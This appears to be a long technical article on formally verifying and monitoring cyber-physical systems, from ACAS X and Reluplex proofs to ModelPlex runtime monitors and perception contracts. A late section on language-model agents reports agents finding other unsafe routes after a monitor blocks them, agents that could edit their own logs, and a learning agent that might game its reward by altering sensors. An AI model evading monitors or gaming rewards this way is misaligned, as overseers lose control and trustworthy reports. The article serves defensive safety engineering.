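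KeYmaera completed 85% of the steps in the robot proofs automatically, and people guided the rest. Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that verification "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic". They suggest using the tool ModelPlex to derive monitors from the proofs. The monitors compare the model with the sensor readings while the robot runs.

### Collision avoidance for aircraft

Mitsch and colleagues could choose controllers that suited their proofs. ACAS X was a harder case because other people had designed it. It is a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing for large aircraft, and it gives pilots instructions such as "climb" or "do not climb". Its core is a table that scores every instruction in many situations.

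Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), judged the table too large to verify directly, since it defines more than 29 million regions. Instead, they worked out when each instruction is safe, as a condition on the distance between the aircraft, their relative height and their speeds. They then proved in KeYmaera that if every instruction meets its condition, the aircraft never have a near mid-air collision, which means being within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The theorem makes four assumptions:

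- Neither aircraft turns, and they approach each other at a constant horizontal speed.
- The other aircraft keeps climbing or descending at the same rate.
- The pilot follows every instruction, either immediately or within a fixed delay, and changes vertical speed at a minimum rate.
- The positions and speeds in the condition are the true ones.

They then used the condition to check the table itself. They looked up 4,461,600 head-on situations in the July 2014 version, assuming that the pilot reacts immediately. In 44,306 of them, about 1%, the instruction did not meet its condition. In 11,524 of these, the other aircraft was too close for any instruction to work, but in the remaining 32,782 a different instruction would have been safe.

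In one such case, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet a second, so they meet in 20 seconds. The pilot's aircraft is climbing at 33 feet a second. The other is 600 feet higher and descending at 25 feet a second. If both keep their vertical speeds, the pilot's aircraft passes 560 feet above the other. ACAS X issues "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, the aircraft climbs only another 68 feet, and the other one passes about 32 feet above it.

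ACAS X can correct itself with a later instruction, and it sometimes delays a strong one to avoid disturbing pilots unnecessarily. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore added a weaker condition, under which an instruction is "safeable" if a later one can still prevent the near-collision. They tested the next version of the table in all 648 billion of its stored situations, which took a computer cluster about eight days. About 15 billion instructions were unsafe by the original condition even though a safe alternative existed. By the weaker condition, there were between 32 million and 899 million such cases.

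Most of that range comes from assumptions about the pilot. Both extremes are based on a 5-second delay before the pilot responds. For the low figure, the pilot hardly changes vertical speed during that delay, while for the high one, the pilot may accelerate at up to half the acceleration of gravity. Some of the cases are also harmless, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary. Jeannin and colleagues gave the cases to the developers for further testing. The developers had already found the "do not climb" problem through simulation and were fixing it.

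The sensor assumption is less realistic here than in the robot proofs. The comparison with the table assumes an "omniscient observer" who has the exact positions and speeds, whereas the real system estimates them, and Jeannin and colleagues left sensor error to future work. Errors in relative height look easy to cover because the theorem holds for a forbidden zone of any size. Extending the zone from 100 to 150 feet vertically would cover an error of 50 feet. Errors in speed are harder to cover, because an error of 5 feet a second in the climb rate grows to a height error of 100 feet in 20 seconds. The comparison also covered only the situations stored in the table, although the real system interpolates between them.

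### Proofs about the neural network version

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, instructs aircraft to turn left or right. Its table takes up more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so developers explored replacing it with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 MB in total. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved properties of these networks.

Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns in each direction, and the system chooses the option with the lowest score. The 300 ReLU nodes in between pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If an engineer knew which nodes were passing their numbers on, the network would reduce to linear equations, which are easy to solve, but there are 2³⁰⁰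 combinations to consider.

The Reluplex algorithm avoids trying them all. It searches for an input that violates a property, and at first allows a node's input and output to be inconsistent. It then repairs these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only when a node has needed repair five times. If the search ends without finding a violation, the property holds for every input in the chosen range.

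Two of the ten properties require that a network never output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, and both held for all 42 networks tested. Another requires that the score for "clear of conflict" stay below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues proved it for 41 networks, using about 110 hours of computing, and ran out of time on four. A related property failed on 35 networks, but the fault turned out to be in the property. The networks' behaviour was acceptable because they are strongly biased towards repeating the previous instruction.

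These guarantees are about sensor readings. "Directly ahead" stands for a range of input numbers, and the theorem does not model the aircraft's motion. If the radar reports the wrong direction, the theorem is still true, but it applies to an encounter that is not taking place. Even with perfect sensors, ruling out the advisory "clear of conflict" does not rule out an advisory to turn into the other aircraft. Reluplex also uses rounded arithmetic for speed. It checks the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues note that this check does not guarantee correct results.

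An engineer can handle bounded sensor error by proving the property for a wider range of inputs. For an error of up to 2 degrees in direction, the range extends 2 degrees further on each side. A conclusion about collisions also requires the equations of motion and a proof that covers many decisions in a row.

### Later results

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) joins the two kinds of proof. The engineer first uses differential dynamic logic to prove that a set of permitted actions, called a control envelope, is safe for unlimited time. For the stopping robot, the envelope permits braking at any time and acceleration when the test succeeds. The network may then learn to choose any action within the envelope, for example to give passengers a smoother ride. The remaining proof must show that the network's outputs never leave the envelope, which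 is a property of inputs and outputs like those of ACAS Xu. The combined theorem is about positions, and it applies to the real vehicle if the equations are accurate and the inputs are correct.

Fulton and Platzer describe an algorithm that lets a reinforcement learning agent keep learning but restricts it to actions that the proof permits. This keeps the agent safe during training if the differential equations are accurate. When the readings stop matching the equations, the algorithm lifts the restriction. A refined version then rewards the agent for reducing the difference between the predicted and observed values. In their experiments, this quickly brought the agent back to familiar conditions. But the reward depends on observations, so an agent that could alter its sensors might reduce the difference that way.

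*Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to search all environments within stated limits for one in which a drone with a fixed flight policy fails its mission. The model includes obstacles, no-fly zones, altitude limits and the battery. If the solver finds nothing, the policy works in every environment within those limits, which no number of simulated flights could show. The model is simplified, with movement in discrete steps. As with the robot, a drone that could misjudge its position by 10 m would need no-fly zones 10 m wider in the model.

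*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies the Reluplex method to convolutional networks, a type often used to process images. A proof about a network that estimates distances from images still needs a separate bound on the error of those estimates.

If engineers can describe a machine's motion with equations, a proof can give a guarantee about the world, provided that the physical model is accurate enough and the sensor error stays within its bound. In the robot proofs, the error bound Δp is fixed regardless of how the robot drives. But driving can affect the sensor, as fast filling does in the foaming tank. If the robot estimates its location by counting wheel turns, cornering fast enough to make the wheels slip can push the error past Δp.

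## Monitors that check assumptions while the system runs

An engineer finishes a proof about a robot before the robot moves, so the proof cannot show that the wheels are slipping today. A runtime monitor might detect the slipping. The monitor is a program that receives the sensor readings and the controller's commands while the system runs, and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback when some condition fails.

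### What a finite trace can settle

A monitor works from a trace, the list of readings and commands so far. The list is always finite, which limits what any monitor can establish. For the water tank:

| Condition | Can a finite trace confirm it? | Can a finite trace refute it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reading always stays below 90 cm | No | Yes, with one reading of 90 or more |
| The reading reaches 50 cm at some time | Yes, with one such reading | No |
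| Whenever the inlet shuts, it later opens again | No | No |
| The reading reaches 50 cm within a minute | Yes | Yes, once the minute is over |

Computer scientists call the first condition a safety property, because any violation happens at a definite moment and nothing later can undo it. To generate a monitor for a safety property, a translation program determines what the monitor has to store. The monitor for the first condition stores nothing and compares each reading with 90. The monitor for "the inlet shuts within 5 seconds of every alarm" has to store the time of the earliest alarm still without a response.

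Conditions about the water are harder to check. If the gauge is within 5 cm of the true level, a reading of 95 refutes "the water always stays below 90". A reading under 85 shows that the water is currently below 90, and readings in between are inconclusive. The assumption "the gauge is always within 5 cm" is a safety property too, but it refers to the true level, which is not in the trace. A monitor can refute it only by using another assumption, such as a known rate of inflow, and no trace can confirm it.

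### From a proof to a monitor

Mitsch and Platzer (2016) point out in *ModelPlex* that detecting an accident is too late to prevent it. For example, an alarm that sounds when a water tank overflows cannot undo the spill. Monitoring the invariant from the safety proof is also too late, because the proof no longer guarantees safety once the invariant is false. Their method, also called ModelPlex, derives an earlier check from the proof.

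Their example is also a water tank. At least every ε seconds, the controller measures the level x and chooses a flow f, which is negative for draining. The model allows any flow from −1 to (m − x)/ε, where m is the maximum level, so the tank cannot overfill before the next decision. ModelPlex then works as follows:

1. The engineer proves in differential dynamic logic that every run of the model keeps the level between 0 and m.
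2. ModelPlex writes down a different claim, that *at least one* run of the model leads from the previous state to the current one.
3. A theorem prover simplifies this claim. It cannot finish the proof, because the claim depends on measurements that nobody has taken yet. What remains is a condition in ordinary arithmetic.
4. While the tank operates, the monitor puts the measured values into this condition.

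With a plus sign for current values and t⁺ for the time since the last decision, the condition is

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε,  x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺,  0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε,  x ≥ 0,  x⁺ ≥ 0.

Suppose m is 100 cm, ε is 2 seconds and the level is 94 cm. The fastest permitted flow is 3 cm a second. If the controller chooses 2 cm a second, the level 2 seconds later must be 98 cm, and a measurement of 99 cm violates the condition.

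The theorem says that every sampled state is safe if the following hold:

- Every run of the model is safe from a certain set of starting states, and the real system starts in one of them.
- Every pair of successive states passes the monitor.
- Quantities that the model treats as constant, such as the height of the tank, stay constant. Irrelevant ones, such as the water's temperature, may change.
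- The measured states are the true ones.

When a step passes the monitor, the model could have made the same step. A series of such steps is therefore a run of the model, and every run of the model is safe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of a safety model for self-driving cars, describes this as finishing the proof at runtime. The theorem covers only the moments when the monitor takes a sample. To cover the time between samples, Mitsch and Platzer also need a limit on how far reality can depart from the model.

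A monitor can raise an alarm even when the system is safe. In *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer proves that a ball never bounces above its starting height, using a model in which it loses no speed when it hits the ground. The monitor derived from this proof raises an alarm for any real ball, because real balls do lose speed. They still stay below their starting height, so the conclusion holds even though the model's assumption is false. Frequent alarms of this kind are a sign that the model needs revising.

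### What happens after an alarm

ModelPlex uses the Simplex arrangement, in which a complicated, unverified controller normally runs the system and a simpler, safe one can take over. Three monitors trigger the switch. They check only the complicated controller's decisions and their results, so that controller may be a neural network.

The controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the valve. If the level is 94 and the controller commands 4 cm a second, the monitor substitutes a safe command. The model monitor, described above, compares successive states. The prediction monitor checks one step ahead, allowing for a bounded error in the model. If the real inflow may exceed the commanded flow by 0.5 cm a second, a command of 3 at a level of 94 could bring the water to 101, so the monitor limits the command to 2.5.

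The prediction monitor matters because the other two cannot guarantee safety when the physical system behaves unexpectedly. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove that a fallback preserves safety if it replaces a bad command before the command takes effect. For unexpected physical behaviour, they prove only that the system would have stayed safe if the fallback had taken over at the start of the step in which the deviation occurred. The monitor can detect the deviation only from the next measurement, when that step is over.

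A fallback also needs to be safe in the circumstances that trigger it. Shutting the inlet works whatever the gauge shows, as long as water has no other way in. An aircraft cannot stop, so its fallback is another manoeuvre, and choosing a safe one usually requires knowing where the other aircraft is. If the alarm sounded because the position data are wrong, the fallback may depend on the same wrong data.

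### When the readings are inexact

Readings from a real gauge would violate the equation x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ at almost every step. Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 version therefore allows an error of up to Δ. Its monitor checks whether some true level within Δ of the previous reading could lead, under the model, to some level within Δ of the current reading.

Suppose Δ is 5 cm and the reading is 60 cm. After 2 seconds of filling at 2 cm a second, the model predicts a rise of 4 cm, and any reading from 54 to 74 cm passes. Even a reading of 64 cm, exactly as predicted, is weak evidence about the water, because the true level could have risen 14 cm, from 55 to 69.

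The guarantee still holds because the controller becomes more cautious. The engineer has to prove in advance that, after any step the model allows, every level within Δ of the new reading is safe. When two readings pass the monitor, the model allows a step that ends in the second reading, so every level within Δ of that reading is safe. The true water level is therefore safe if the sensor's error is at most Δ, but the monitor does not establish that bound. Mitsch and Platzer assume that the sensors are not faulty and leave faulty ones to sensor fusion, which includes Marzullo's intervals.

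Comparing only two readings at a time also lets errors accumulate. Over n steps, the true value can differ from the model's prediction by up to 2Δ(n + 1) without an alarm. For the tank, that is 100 cm after nine steps. A "rolling" estimate fixes this by carrying forward the range of levels compatible with all readings so far. Suppose the inlet is shut, so the level should stay constant, and the gauge shows 60, 64, 68 and 72 cm. No two successive readings differ by more than 10 cm, so the pairwise monitor passes them all. The rolling monitor narrows the possible level to 55–65 cm after the first reading, 59–65 after the second and 63–65 after the third. The fourth reading requires a level of 67–77 cm, which does not overlap with that range, so the monitor raises an alarm.

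This alarm means the model and the sensor bound cannot both be right. Rain may be getting into the tank, or the gauge may be drifting, but the readings alone do not show which.

Mitsch and Platzer tested their monitors in simulations with random disturbances. When the simulated sensors were exact, the monitors classified every step correctly. In the water tank simulation with inexact sensors, 94% of the steps the monitor passed had followed the model, and it passed 93% of all the steps that followed the model.

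### Estimating the risk of a hidden state

A monitor can output the probability that the system is in a dangerous state, rather than a pass or an alarm. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) describes an aeroplane that is about to land while a maintenance vehicle may cross the runway. The plane's perception software reports the vehicle's position, with errors. The monitor contains a world model of how the plane and the vehicle can move, and a sensor model that gives the probability of each report in each state. It uses the reports so far to calculate the probability of each current state, multiplies each probability by the risk in that state and adds up the results. When a choice has no known probability, such as whether the driver waits, the monitor assumes the option that makes the risk highest.

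The core of the calculation is Bayes' rule, which a simpler invented case shows better. Suppose a state is unsafe with probability 1% and does not change between readings. The sensor misses an unsafe state 5% of the time, and gives a false alarm in a safe state 10% of the time. After one "clear" reading,

P(unsafe | clear) = (0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.90) ≈ 0.056%.

A clear reading is 18 times as likely in a safe state as in an unsafe one (a probability of 0.90 versus 0.05), so it divides the odds of danger by 18. A second clear reading divides them by 18 again, but only if the two readings' errors are independent.

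| Evidence | Probability that the state is unsafe |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1% |
| One clear reading | 0.056% |
| Two clear readings with independent errors | 0.003% |
| Two clear readings, of which the second always copies the first | 0.056% |
| Two clear readings, of which the second copies the first half the time | 0.031% |
| One alarm | 8.8% |

Copying half the time makes the risk ten times as high as it would be with full independence. In the last row, more than nine in ten alarms are false even though the sensor is fairly good, so the fallback has to cause little enough disruption to be used often.

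The result also depends on whether the sensor model is right. If something forces the sensor to show "clear" whenever the state is unsafe, the risk after a clear reading is about 1.1%, slightly higher than before the reading. A monitor using the original sensor model would still calculate 0.056%, about a twentieth of the actual risk.

Designers can model repeated errors by giving the sensor a state of its own, such as "working" or "stuck", but this can make the calculation harder. Junges and colleagues compared two methods on 50 random traces per problem, with a limit of one second per reading. The standard method, filtering, updates its estimate after every reading. When the model contains both probabilities and unknown choices, filtering has to track a whole set of estimates, and this set can double in size with each pair of states added to the model. On a simple version of the airport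 problem, filtering stayed within the limit on all 50 traces. On a version whose sensor could switch between two states, it failed on all 50 within the first 100 readings. Their method, which builds a new model from the trace and solves it, handled all 50 traces up to 100 readings. It runs in polynomial time, although it slows down as the trace grows, and filtering did better on some problems. Ignoring unlikely states to save memory is unsafe, because a later reading may show that the system is in one of them.

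Somebody also has to supply the probabilities. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses models that give a range for each probability instead of a single number, and the monitor reports the highest risk consistent with those ranges. In the invented case, if the miss rate lies between 5% and 20%, the monitor would use 20% and report a risk of 0.22% after one clear reading. This protects against moderately wrong numbers, but not against a sensor that behaves outside the ranges, as a tampered one would.

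### Monitors for language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a database, a payment service or a robot arm. A monitor can check each call before it takes effect, much as ModelPlex's controller monitor checks commands to a valve. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of ways to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in such agents. They judge runtime monitoring to be the most mature enforcement method. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by 65%. However, the guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

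A typical rule is that an agent must log in before it reads any data. This is a safety property of the log, so a monitor can enforce it completely. Rules that matter over a whole task are harder to enforce this way. Dantas and colleagues studied agents that handled transactions. Monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, a loss the researchers call the "verifier tax". After a block, the agents found other unsafe routes. The result suggests that a high blocking rate is a poor measure of safety, but it comes from one study, and the researchers give seven of their nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty.

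The rules a monitor enforces are often wrong, and it can perfectly enforce a rule that was mistranslated. On one benchmark, language models translated English descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 25% to 34% of the translations had the right meaning.

Even a correct rule about tool calls is a rule about readings. If an agent that runs the tank calls a "shut inlet" tool and the tool returns "done", the log satisfies the rule that the agent must shut the inlet at 86 cm, but if the valve is jammed, the water keeps rising. To detect this, a monitor has to check the effect of the call, which is much less reliable than reading a log. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots and other physical equipment, reports a benchmark on which thirteen detectors based on vision-language models judged whether a robot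 had succeeded at handling an object. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. If it were right 77% of the time about successes and failures alike, a verdict of "success" would divide the odds of failure by only 3.3, compared with 18 for the invented sensor above.

The definition of success can also be wrong. Li and colleagues cite another analysis in which about a quarter of the failed episodes involved either a success condition missing from the robot's instructions or a programmed check that contradicted those instructions.

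### Monitors that share a sensor with the controller

The main objection to monitoring is that a monitor that uses the controller's own sensor shares that sensor's faults. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, describe this problem in robots that use a learned world model to predict the results of an action before taking it. A safety checker can use the same predictions. If an attacker corrupts the camera input, the checker starts with wrong information about the room, and a confident wrong prediction can make a dangerous action look certified. The researchers call this a "predictive safety illusion".

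The objection holds for some faults but not others. Suppose a ModelPlex monitor uses the tank's only gauge, and the gauge freezes at 60 cm while inflow raises the water level by 2 cm a second. The model predicts 64 cm after 2 seconds, so an exact monitor raises an alarm at once, and a rolling monitor that allows 5 cm of error raises one after about 10 cm of filling. Both can detect the fault because the known inflow provides a second source of information. But if the gauge has always read 10 cm low, every change in the reading matches the model until the tank overflows, so the monitor misses the fault, just as it would miss the undetectable attacks that Pasqualetti and colleagues studied.

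One response is to keep several models. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes learning systems that take only actions that every plausible model permits, and discard a model when its predictions fail. The tank's controller could include a model in which the gauge reads 10 cm low. No reading would rule this model out while the water stays in the tank, so the controller would have to leave the top 10 cm empty permanently. This is safe but wastes capacity, and it covers only faults the designers thought of.

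Adding an independent sensor works better. A float switch that trips at 95 cm reveals that the gauge reads low, because the gauge shows only 85 at that point, and it does so well before an overflow. Suppose the hypothetical sensor above is paired with a second, independent sensor with the same error rates, and the monitor acts when either one gives an alarm. The monitor then misses only 0.25% of unsafe states instead of 5%, but the false alarm rate rises from 10% to 19%, and operators who face too many false alarms have a reason to turn the monitor off. If the second sensor always makes the same errors as the first, neither rate changes.

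If the controller can affect its own sensors, the float switch also needs its own wire to the monitor, out of the controller's reach, and the monitor needs its own way to shut the inlet. Likewise, a payment agent may be able to edit its own log, so its monitor should get the account balance directly from the bank, through a login that the agent cannot use.

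## Experiments on learned perception inside verified systems

In the robot proofs, the bound on sensor error came from a data sheet or an experiment. This works for a gauge, because an engineer can write down how its reading depends on the water level. Suppose the tank's owner replaces the gauge with a camera, and a neural network estimates the level from each picture. A level of 80 cm produces one picture at noon, another at dusk and another when a spider is on the lens. No formula lists all the pictures that a level of 80 cm can produce, so the engineer has no premise from which to prove anything about the estimate.

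The proof needs an assumption about which pictures can occur at which level. If it allowed any picture at any level, the camera could show a full tank as empty, and no controller would be safe. But *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) finds no established way to describe the range of real-world images mathematically.

### Robustness is not accuracy

Engineers can often prove that an image network is robust. For example, they might prove that changing every pixel in a particular photograph by up to 1% never moves the network's estimate by more than 2 cm. This guarantee covers only the readings. A network that outputs "60 cm" for every picture is perfectly robust, even when that estimate is wrong.

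If someone measured the level when taking the photograph, the proof also bounds the error on very similar pictures of the same level. But most real changes alter the pixels more than this. A shadow darkens thousands of pixels by far more than 1%, and a slight turn of the camera changes nearly all of them, even though the turn can be described by a single number. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) make this objection to pixel bounds in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*. They instead construct a mapping from states to images that they can bound, so a proof can cover a whole range of views.

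A survey by Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, describes related work that computes exactly what a pinhole camera would capture in a scene made of triangles. In this work, a formula connects states to images, and the conclusions are about positions. The scenes are synthetic, and the largest, with up to 800 edges, took about an hour to analyse.

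### A generative model in place of the camera

Many of the experiments concern the single task of keeping an aircraft on the centre line while it taxis. Boeing has been developing an experimental system for this. Its neural network, TaxiNet, uses an image from a camera on the aircraft to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line. A controller then uses these estimates to steer.

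Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (a different Katz from the one who led the Reluplex work), studied a small version of the task. Their pictures came from a flight simulator, shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels. They proceeded as follows:

1. They collected 10,000 pictures at known positions on a 200-metre stretch of one runway, and used them to train a generator, a network that produces similar pictures. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and angle, plus two free numbers that stand for everything else, such as whether a centre-line dash is in view.
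2. They joined the generator to the controller. The combined network turns four numbers into a steering angle, which makes it simple enough for existing proof tools.
3. They divided the possible positions and angles into 16,384 cells and computed the smallest and largest steering angle in each. The equations of motion then showed which cells the aircraft could reach next.

The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts there at a reasonably small angle. If it starts within 10 degrees of straight, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there.

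These conclusions are stated in terms of positions, but they hold only for pictures that the generator can produce. How well those pictures match what the camera captures has to be measured. For each training picture, Katz and colleagues computed the distance to the nearest picture the generator could make. This check exposed a rival generator that left out large parts of the centre-line dashes. A proof using the rival would have been just as valid, but it would have applied to a runway with some of its markings missing.

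The team also narrowed the permitted range of the two free numbers from ±1 to ±0.8, because they saw that extreme values often produced pictures with odd artefacts. This hardly affected the match with the training pictures. The narrower range is reasonable if no camera would ever produce the artefacts, but that assumption was not proved.

Even if the generated pictures closely match real ones, a real picture may differ slightly from all of them, and that difference may greatly change the controller's output. Robustness proofs could help by covering all pictures within a small distance of the generated ones. Katz and colleagues left adding such proofs to future work, along with other weather and times of day.

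### Error rates from test images

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced both the camera and the network with a table of probabilities, without modelling the images. They built the table by running the full TaxiNet on 11,108 test images with known positions and counting how often it gave each answer. For example, TaxiNet got the heading right in 4,748 of 7,035 images (67.5%) when the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, but in only 51.6% when it was pointing right.

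A model checker, a program that examines all possible behaviours of a model, then combines the table with simple rules for steering and motion. It computes the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far within a given number of steps. This calculation is exact for the model, but the table is an estimate that applies only if the images in operation are independent draws from the same distribution as the test images.

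TaxiNet's overall accuracy was 62%, but it varied with the aircraft's position. The network placed the aircraft correctly in 84% of images from the centre and 25% of images from the far left. In another 38% of the far-left images, it reported that the aircraft was in the centre. Separate figures for each position matter because the network's output affects steering, so one mistake can take the aircraft to a place where further mistakes are more likely.

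The table's entries are also uncertain. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the final probability, but their tool could not analyze more than four steps in two hours, and they left out errors that never occurred in the data. For example, TaxiNet never mistook a left-pointing aircraft for a right-pointing one in 2,101 images, but by the usual rule of thumb, the true rate of that error could still be about 0.14%.

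To improve safety, an added check on the network's internal values rejects suspicious images, and the system then takes another. About 18% of test images failed the check. If failures were independent, ten images in a row would fail about once in 30 million attempts. But consecutive images show the same taxiway in the same light, so a second failure is much more likely after a first.

### Independent and clustered failures

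An invented example shows why the pattern of failures matters. An aircraft's network fails on 1% of images, and each trip involves 100 images. The failures could be independent, come in blocks of ten when the aircraft crosses a patch of glare, or all fall on one trip in a hundred, when the sun is low and every image fails.

| How the failures occur | Risk per trip if one failure causes an accident | Risk per trip if it takes five in a row |
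| --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 63% | About 1 in 100 million |
| In blocks of ten | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| On one trip in a hundred | 1% | 1% |

All three networks would get the same score on a large set of shuffled test images. For a controller that can tolerate a few bad estimates, as most can, assuming independence underestimates the risk in the last row by a factor of about a million.

TaxiNet's failures cluster in dark images. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided its test images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. Watson and colleagues then built a separate table for each condition and computed the highest probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centre line over 40 steps, given at least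 a 90% probability that it starts centred and straight.

| Lighting over the 40 steps | Highest probability of failure |
| --- | --- |
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Redrawn at random at every step (one pooled table) | 30.7% |

The pooled table, which the 2023 method would use, gives a figure ten times too high for a bright run and just over half the correct figure for a dark run.

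Watson and colleagues also prove a bound for lighting that changes in an unknown order. If each stretch of taxiing, in any listed condition, fails with a probability of at most ε, and a successful stretch leaves the aircraft fit to start the next one, then a run of k stretches in any order fails with a probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For ε = 1% and ten stretches, that is 9.6%. An expert has to list the conditions beforehand and supply images of each, so the bound does not cover snow, for example, if there are no images of it. Within each condition, they still treat the measured frequencies as the true probabilities.

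### Perception contracts

A perception contract starts from what the rest of the system can tolerate, whereas the methods so far start from what the network does. The contract is a stated bound on the perception component's error, and an engineer proves the rest of the system safe assuming that bound holds. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares it to a speedometer with a known error of at most 5 miles an hour. The 5 cm bound on the tank's gauge serves the same purpose.

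In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) built an early version for a simulated electric car that keeps to its lane. They divided the car's possible positions and angles into regions. In each region, they fitted a line to the network's estimates to correct for steady bias. An optimiser then found the largest error around that line for which the controller would still act safely. The controller counted as safe if no step increased the car's tracking error, which combines its distance from the lane centre with its angle. Finally, a tool that checks C code confirmed that the controller meets this requirement whenever the estimates stay within the bounds.

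The proof does not establish whether the real network stays within the bounds, so Hsieh and colleagues measured how often its estimates did. With the finest division, more than 90% of the estimates complied in some regions and almost none in others. Near the lane centre the permitted error shrinks to zero, because when the tracking error is already zero, any mistake increases it. They consider the violations there harmless, since a car in the middle of its lane is in little danger. They are probably right, but the proof doesn't cover those regions, and a weaker requirement, such as staying within 20 cm of the centre, would have suited those regions better. A simulated robot that drives between rows of crops showed the same pattern.

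Compliance also depended on the test conditions, and was higher when the tests used only two-lane roads instead of three road types. Later work used this dependence to search for safe operating conditions. According to Mitra and colleagues, researchers start with a wide range of conditions and shrink it until the network meets the contract, and one team used this method to find safe ranges of sun angle and ambient light for automated landing.

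Mitra and colleagues point out that no proof tool can show that a network meets such a contract, because the contract relates the estimate to the true state, which is not an input to the network. For the same reason, a monitor cannot simply check the contract while the car drives, just as it could not confirm the bound on the tank's gauge from the readings alone.

### How a statistical bound enters a proof

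Counting can still support a conclusion about whole trips. The argument has three steps:

1. An engineer proves that if every estimate on a trip meets the contract, the trip is safe.
2. Tests on independent images show, with 95% confidence, that the network violates the contract at a rate of at most p.
3. A trip of T images therefore includes a violation with a probability of at most T × p.

The third step holds whether or not the failures cluster, provided that p applies to the images at every moment of the trip. However, p must be very small for the bound to be useful on a long trip. If 3,000 test images include no violation, p is about 0.1%, and the bound for a trip of 100 images is 10%. An hour's drive at ten images a second uses 36,000 images. A bound below 1% for that drive requires p to be below 1 in 3.6 million, which takes about 11 million test images without a violation. The test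 images must be independent, and successive frames from one drive are not.

Testers could reach the same figure without a proof. Three hundred independent hour-long drives without an accident would also show, with 95% confidence, that the risk per drive is below 1%, and those drives also contain about 11 million images. So the proof does not much reduce the amount of data testers need, but it lets them collect the images without letting the new controller drive, and reuse them when someone changes the controller. They can also learn from a violation where the network is weak before anyone has an accident.

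### When conditions change

The second step assumes that the images in use resemble the test images. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) quantify that assumption in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. They also count errors in each state, but keep a range for every probability. An error seen in 20 of 200 tests, for instance, would get a range of roughly 6% to 15%. The model checker then assumes the worst values within the ranges. This gives a nested guarantee that, with 95% confidence in the data, a run succeeds with at least the computed probability.

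Before using the system somewhere new, researchers collect data there and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old ranges. If that probability is high, the old guarantee carries over with that much confidence. Wider ranges are more likely to contain the new rates, but they also lower the success probability that the model checker can prove.

They tested the check on a simulated agent that must come within 2 units of a target whose position it estimates with noise. The proved success rate was at least 58%. In four fresh samples from the original environment, every run succeeded, and the check gave a confidence of 65% to 78%. When they shifted the estimates by 2.45 to 3 units in ten further environments, the success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the check gave a confidence of zero each time.

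This separation is perfect, but the cases were easy. Every shift was larger than the 2-unit target radius, and Peper and colleagues excluded smaller shifts because they could not tell whether those environments were outside the ranges. Operators would find mild shifts the hardest to notice. The reported confidence is also the median over all states, so it may be lower in up to half of them, whereas the theorem applies to a stricter version of the method. The fresh data also require measurements of true states in the new environment. A simulator already provides these, but a real taxiway requires a second, better instrument.

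The other experiment used a standard simulated task in which a car must climb out of a valley. A network estimated the car's position from noisy images. The model checker proved a success rate of 99.9% from some starting states, including one where the car is already moving towards the goal at top speed.

A learned world model adds an estimate of how the environment responds to actions. The position paper *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) cites experiments in which agents learned such models with a measured bound on how far the predicted transitions and rewards differ from the real ones. These bounds tend to be conservative, and they often assume that the data distribution stays fixed or that the agent has already explored everything.

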